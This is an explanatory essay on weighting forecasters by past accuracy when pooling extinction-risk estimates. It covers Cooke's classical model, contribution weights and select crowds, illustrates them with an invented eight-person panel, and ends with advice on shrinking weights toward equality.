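A short derivation shows how much difference individual weights can make. Write w̄ for the average weight and L̄ for the unweighted average of the log-odds. The weighted average is the average of wL divided by w̄. The covariance of weights and log-odds is the average of wL minus w̄L̄, so

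weighted average = L̄ + cov(w, L) / w̄

A covariance is a correlation r multiplied by the two standard deviations, which gives

shift in log-odds = r × (σ_w / w̄) × σ_L

The middle term is the coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. It measures how unequal the weights are. For example, it is 0.5 if half the panel has a weight of 0.5 and the other half has a weight of 1.5.

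With that value of 0.5, and a standard deviation of 2 in the log-odds of the extinction estimates (a factor of about 7 in odds), a correlation of 0.1 between weights and log-odds shifts the pooled log-odds by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. This multiplies the pooled odds by about 1.1. A correlation of 0.3 multiplies them by about 1.35, which would raise a pooled estimate of 1.1% to 1.5%, as much as doubling the experts' weight did. Even a perfect correlation would raise it only to 2.9%.

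If the correlation is zero, weighting does not change this average, however unequal the weights are. The r in the formula is the correlation within the panel itself, so sampling error matters only when generalising to other forecasters. FRI found correlations close to zero between overall accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT. If that also holds on the log-odds scale, weights proportional to those accuracy scores would barely change the pooled estimate. Weights based only on accuracy on AI questions could change it more.

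The formula also works for the arithmetic mean, with probabilities in place of log-odds. But accuracy can correlate differently with probabilities than with log-odds, because a few very high answers dominate the correlation with probabilities. For example, giving extra weight to one accurate forecaster who answered 40% could raise the arithmetic mean a lot even if accuracy and log-odds were uncorrelated.

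### Three ways to set the weights

The formula does not specify how to calculate the weights. Researchers have proposed several methods, and three are well tested on questions with known answers.

Roger Cooke's classical model is the oldest. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe how it works. Experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for some quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn, called seed questions. The percentiles create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the outcomes. If sᵢ is the share that actually fell in range i, pᵢ is the expected share and N is the number of questions, the analyst calculates

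2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and looks up how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance (using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom). That probability is the expert's calibration score. Suppose ten outcomes fall 0, 4, 5 and 1 in the four ranges. The score is 0.68. If they fall 0, 1, 4 and 5, so that half of them exceed the expert's 95th percentile, it is about 0.0003.

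The analyst multiplies this calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight, and the analyst picks the cutoff that makes the combined forecast score best. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so the weights depend mostly on calibration.

Cooke and Goossens reviewed 45 expert panels on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes, groundwater and option trading. In 27 of them, the performance-weighted forecast scored better than both the equally weighted forecast and the best single expert. In another 15, one expert received all the weight. But this test used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which biases the result in the method's favor.

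Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights on 80% of the seed questions from later panels and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about once in a thousand tries if the methods were equally good. The advantage came from informativeness, since the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones on the held-out questions, though slightly less well calibrated.

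That is a problem for extinction estimates, which are single probabilities with no range to narrow, so much of the method's proven advantage doesn't apply. Some of it might still apply, because Colson and Cooke also report an earlier analysis of 75 million held-out predictions in which the true value was closer to the performance-weighted median 74% of the time.

In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measure how much each person improves the group's score. On a yes-or-no question, that score is 100 minus 100 times the Brier score of the group's average forecast.

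A person's contribution is the group's score with them minus its score without them, averaged over the questions they answered. People with negative contributions get no weight, and everyone else gets weight in proportion to their contribution. A person therefore gains very little weight by agreeing with a correct crowd and a lot by being right when most of the crowd is wrong.

Budescu and Chen tested this on a website where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 current events. They limited the weighting to the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, because accuracy on fewer questions could easily be luck. Contribution weights closed 28% of the gap between the equally weighted average and a perfect score. About 60% of that improvement came from choosing whom to include, and the rest came from weighting those people unequally. Weights based on people's own accuracy scores, without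 comparison to the group, did worse than equal weights.

They also applied the method to professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank. It improved inflation forecasts but did not significantly improve forecasts of economic growth, which the forecasters had been very poor at predicting. For inflation, a plain average of the top six contributors did best. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later tested contribution weights on a multiyear geopolitical tournament.

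The select-crowd method is simpler still. It ranks people by past accuracy, keeps the top few and averages their estimates equally. Mannes, Soll and Larrick tested it in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), an early version of their work on the method, using 40 sets of laboratory estimates of things like temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 forecasts of US economic indicators. In the laboratory data, averaging everyone gave an error 37% lower than the average person's. Small groups chosen on their whole record gave an error 42% lower, though the difference between the two methods was not quite significant. In the economists' forecasts, the reduction was 21% for averaging everyone and 26% for small groups chosen on their accuracy in the latest round. In both datasets, following the single best past performer was less accurate than averaging everyone.

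*A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) reports that the published version recommended taking the top five. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that small, elite groups beat larger ones in a forecasting competition, in both prediction markets and polls.

Extinction estimates vary so widely that five people may be too few to pool. Keeping k people out of n gives the weights a coefficient of variation of √(n/k − 1), which is 5.7 for the top five of the XPT's 169. With weights that uneven, even a tiny correlation between weight and extinction estimate shifts the pooled estimate a lot. If accuracy were unrelated to extinction estimates, the top five would in effect be chosen at random. With a standard deviation of 2 in natural log-odds, their pooled odds would usually fall between a fifth and five times the full panel's, and a reader could easily mistake that chance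 difference for an effect of accuracy.

### A panel of eight

An invented panel shows how these methods can give different results from weighting by camp. Gina, Hugo, Iris and Jack are superforecasters, and Kira, Liam, Mona and Nils are domain experts. The superforecasters' extinction estimates average 0.4% and the domain experts' average 3%, using the geometric mean of odds. All eight forecast four yes-or-no questions about AI, and A, B and C happened but D didn't. The panelists also gave percentiles for ten numerical questions, and the last column counts the outcomes in each of the four ranges those percentiles define, from lowest to highest.

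| Forecaster | Extinction | A (yes) | B (yes) | C (yes) | D (no) | Outcomes by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 0.05% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 0, 3, 5, 2 |
| Hugo | 0.2% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 0, 2, 6, 2 |
| Iris | 0.8% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 0, 2, 5, 3 |
| Jack | 3% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0, 1, 4, 5 |
| Kira | 0.5% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 0, 4, 5, 1 |
| Liam | 2% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0, 3, 6, 1 |
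| Mona | 5% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 0, 2, 5, 3 |
| Nils | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 2, 2, 3, 3 |

On question A, for example, the panel's average forecast is 47.5%, which scores 72.4. Without Kira, the average drops to 42.9% and the score drops to 67.3, so Kira contributes 5.1 points on that question. Repeating this for every person and question gives the contributions below. The classical weights use calibration alone, with no cutoff and the same information score for everyone.

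| Forecaster | Brier score | Contribution | Contribution weight | Calibration | Classical weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 0.23 | 1.2 | 17% | 0.24 | 15% |
| Hugo | 0.31 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 8% |
| Iris | 0.42 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 2% |
| Jack | 0.55 | −2.9 | 0 | 0.0003 | under 0.1% |
| Kira | 0.11 | 3.6 | 51% | 0.68 | 42% |
| Liam | 0.16 | 2.3 | 32% | 0.49 | 30% |
| Mona | 0.32 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 2% |
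| Nils | 0.50 | −1.7 | 0 | 0.01 | 1% |

The experts are the more accurate camp, with an average Brier score of 0.27 against 0.38 for the superforecasters. Someone comparing camps would therefore give the experts more weight. Kira, Liam and Gina have the three best individual scores, so they make up the select crowd. The methods give these pooled estimates:

| Method | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean | Median |
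|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.1% | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Experts' weight doubled | 1.5% | 4.1% | 2% |
| Classical weights | 0.55% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Contribution weights | 0.53% | 0.91% | 0.5% |
| Top three | 0.37% | 0.85% | 0.5% |

Weighting by camp raises the pooled estimate, while weighting by individual lowers it, whichever average is used. The difference comes from which individuals get the weight, not from the individual methods favouring superforecasters. Contribution weights give the experts 83% of the total, more than the two thirds they get when their camp's weight is doubled. Sharing that 83% equally among the four experts, and the other 17% equally among the superforecasters, would give a pooled estimate of 2.2%. But the experts' share goes entirely to Kira and Liam, the least worried experts, and the superforecasters' share goes to Gina, the least worried person on the panel.

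The shift formula gives the same result. Contribution weights have a correlation of −0.28 with the panel's log-odds and a coefficient of variation of 1.46, and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.76. Multiplying these three numbers gives a shift of −0.73, which roughly halves the odds. Camp weights have a correlation of +0.59 with the log-odds because they give twice Gina's weight to Nils, who has the second-worst Brier score and the highest extinction estimate.

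In real panels, the most worried people in each camp could just as well be the most accurate. Weighting individuals would then raise the estimate by more than weighting camps does.

### Weights built on few questions

Kira gets half the contribution weight based on four questions, which is far too few. Nils gave question D an 80% chance, and nobody else gave it more than 40%. If it had turned out the other way, Nils's weight would have risen from zero to 28%, Gina's would have dropped to zero, and the panel's pooled estimate would have risen from 0.53% to 2.2%. That one outcome determines whether accuracy weighting puts the panel's estimate below or above the equally weighted 1.1%.

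Mannes and colleagues give the example of the economist Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

The classical model can be even more sensitive because its calibration scores vary so much. In one panel that Cooke and Goossens describe, portfolio managers and risk analysts estimated office rents in Dutch cities, and one manager received all the weight. When the researchers removed the 16 seed questions one at a time, eight of the removals changed the combined forecast by about as much as the experts differed from one another. In Colson and Cooke's panels, removing a single question could change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

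One remedy is to shrink the weights towards equality. Budescu and Chen suggest, though they didn't test it, averaging a person's contribution with a constant such as 1/N, where N is the number of forecasters, and relying more on the contribution as the record grows. The same idea works on finished weights that add up to 1:

new weight = W × accuracy weight + (1 − W) × 1/N

Here W runs from 0 for no trust in the record to 1 for complete trust. The shift in the pooled log-odds is exactly W times the shift under complete trust. With W at 0.3, the panel's estimate becomes 0.9% if D doesn't happen and 1.3% if it does, instead of 0.53% and 2.2%. A sensible starting point for W is the reliability of the accuracy scores, since the best guess of someone's skill lies that fraction of the way from the group's average to their own score.

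Another safeguard is to drop each question in turn, recalculate the weights and see how far the estimate moves. On the panel of eight, the contribution-weighted estimate stays between 0.47% and 0.61%, although it would have quadrupled if D had gone the other way. Dropping a question shows whether the estimate depends on it, but not how a different outcome would have changed the estimate. It also can't show that the same optimism about AI helped forecasters on A, B and C, because removing one leaves the other two. An analyst should therefore drop related questions, such as the XPT's four on AI, together.

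Colson and Cooke warn against using the same procedure, which leaves out one question at a time, to judge whether performance weights predict better than equal weights. If one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%, they deserve equal weight after equal numbers of heads and tails, and their combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the remaining results four times as likely under the first expert's forecast as under the second's. Weighting the experts in that proportion gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head likewise gives that head only a 32% chance, so performance weighting always looks worse than it is. Holding out a larger share of the questions, as Colson and Cooke did, reduces the problem.

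Selecting forecasters and weighting them equally often gives more consistent results than fine-tuning each person's weight. Olsson and Loveday compared ten methods on US and European economic forecasts. Most of the methods used only the previous quarter's record. Contribution weights reduced squared error by 4% on average compared with the whole crowd. Weighting the same people equally reduced it by 11%, and the results varied much less from case to case.

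### When equal weights are better

Unequal weights help only if the analyst is fairly sure who is better. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, and the variance of the second one's errors is twice the first's. If the first gets weight w, their average has an error variance of

w² × 1 + (1 − w)² × 2

Suppose two forecasters make uncorrelated errors, with variances of 1 and 2. Averaging their forecasts equally gives an error variance of 0.75. The best weights, two thirds on the better forecaster and one third on the worse, reduce it to 0.67, but giving the larger weight to the worse forecaster raises it to 1. A correct guess therefore lowers the variance by 0.08 and a wrong one raises it by 0.25, so the analyst must be more than 75% sure which forecaster is better for these weights to be worth using. Moving the weights closer to equal reduces the confidence required.

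The XPT's overall scores give little basis for that kind of confidence, since its most and least accurate groups were barely distinguishable. Mannes and colleagues favour averaging everyone when people differ little in skill, when the best are hard to identify, or when estimates often fall on both sides of the truth so that errors cancel. Nobody can check whether errors cancel in estimates of extinction risk. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll said that the select crowd is meant for cases with perhaps 30 to 100 people, which would include the XPT's 88 superforecasters but not a panel of eight.

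LEAP is a better candidate for unequal weights because its accuracy scores could become reasonably reliable. Weights fitted to its questions about the end of 2026 should improve the panel's forecasts for 2027, and FRI could check whether they do. FRI could then apply the same weights, shrunk towards equality, to the panel's catastrophe estimates.

That last step assumes that doing well on the seed questions is relevant to the quantity of interest, which no scoring method can settle. Cooke and Goossens regard this relevance as the key issue in choosing seed questions, and they cite studies in which performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict performance in an expert's own field. If the analyst can't find relevant seed questions, they recommend giving up on performance weighting and choosing a different goal, such as a census of what the experts believe. A reader who thinks accuracy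 on benchmark forecasts is irrelevant to estimating extinction risk should therefore use equal weights and treat the result as a summary of opinion.
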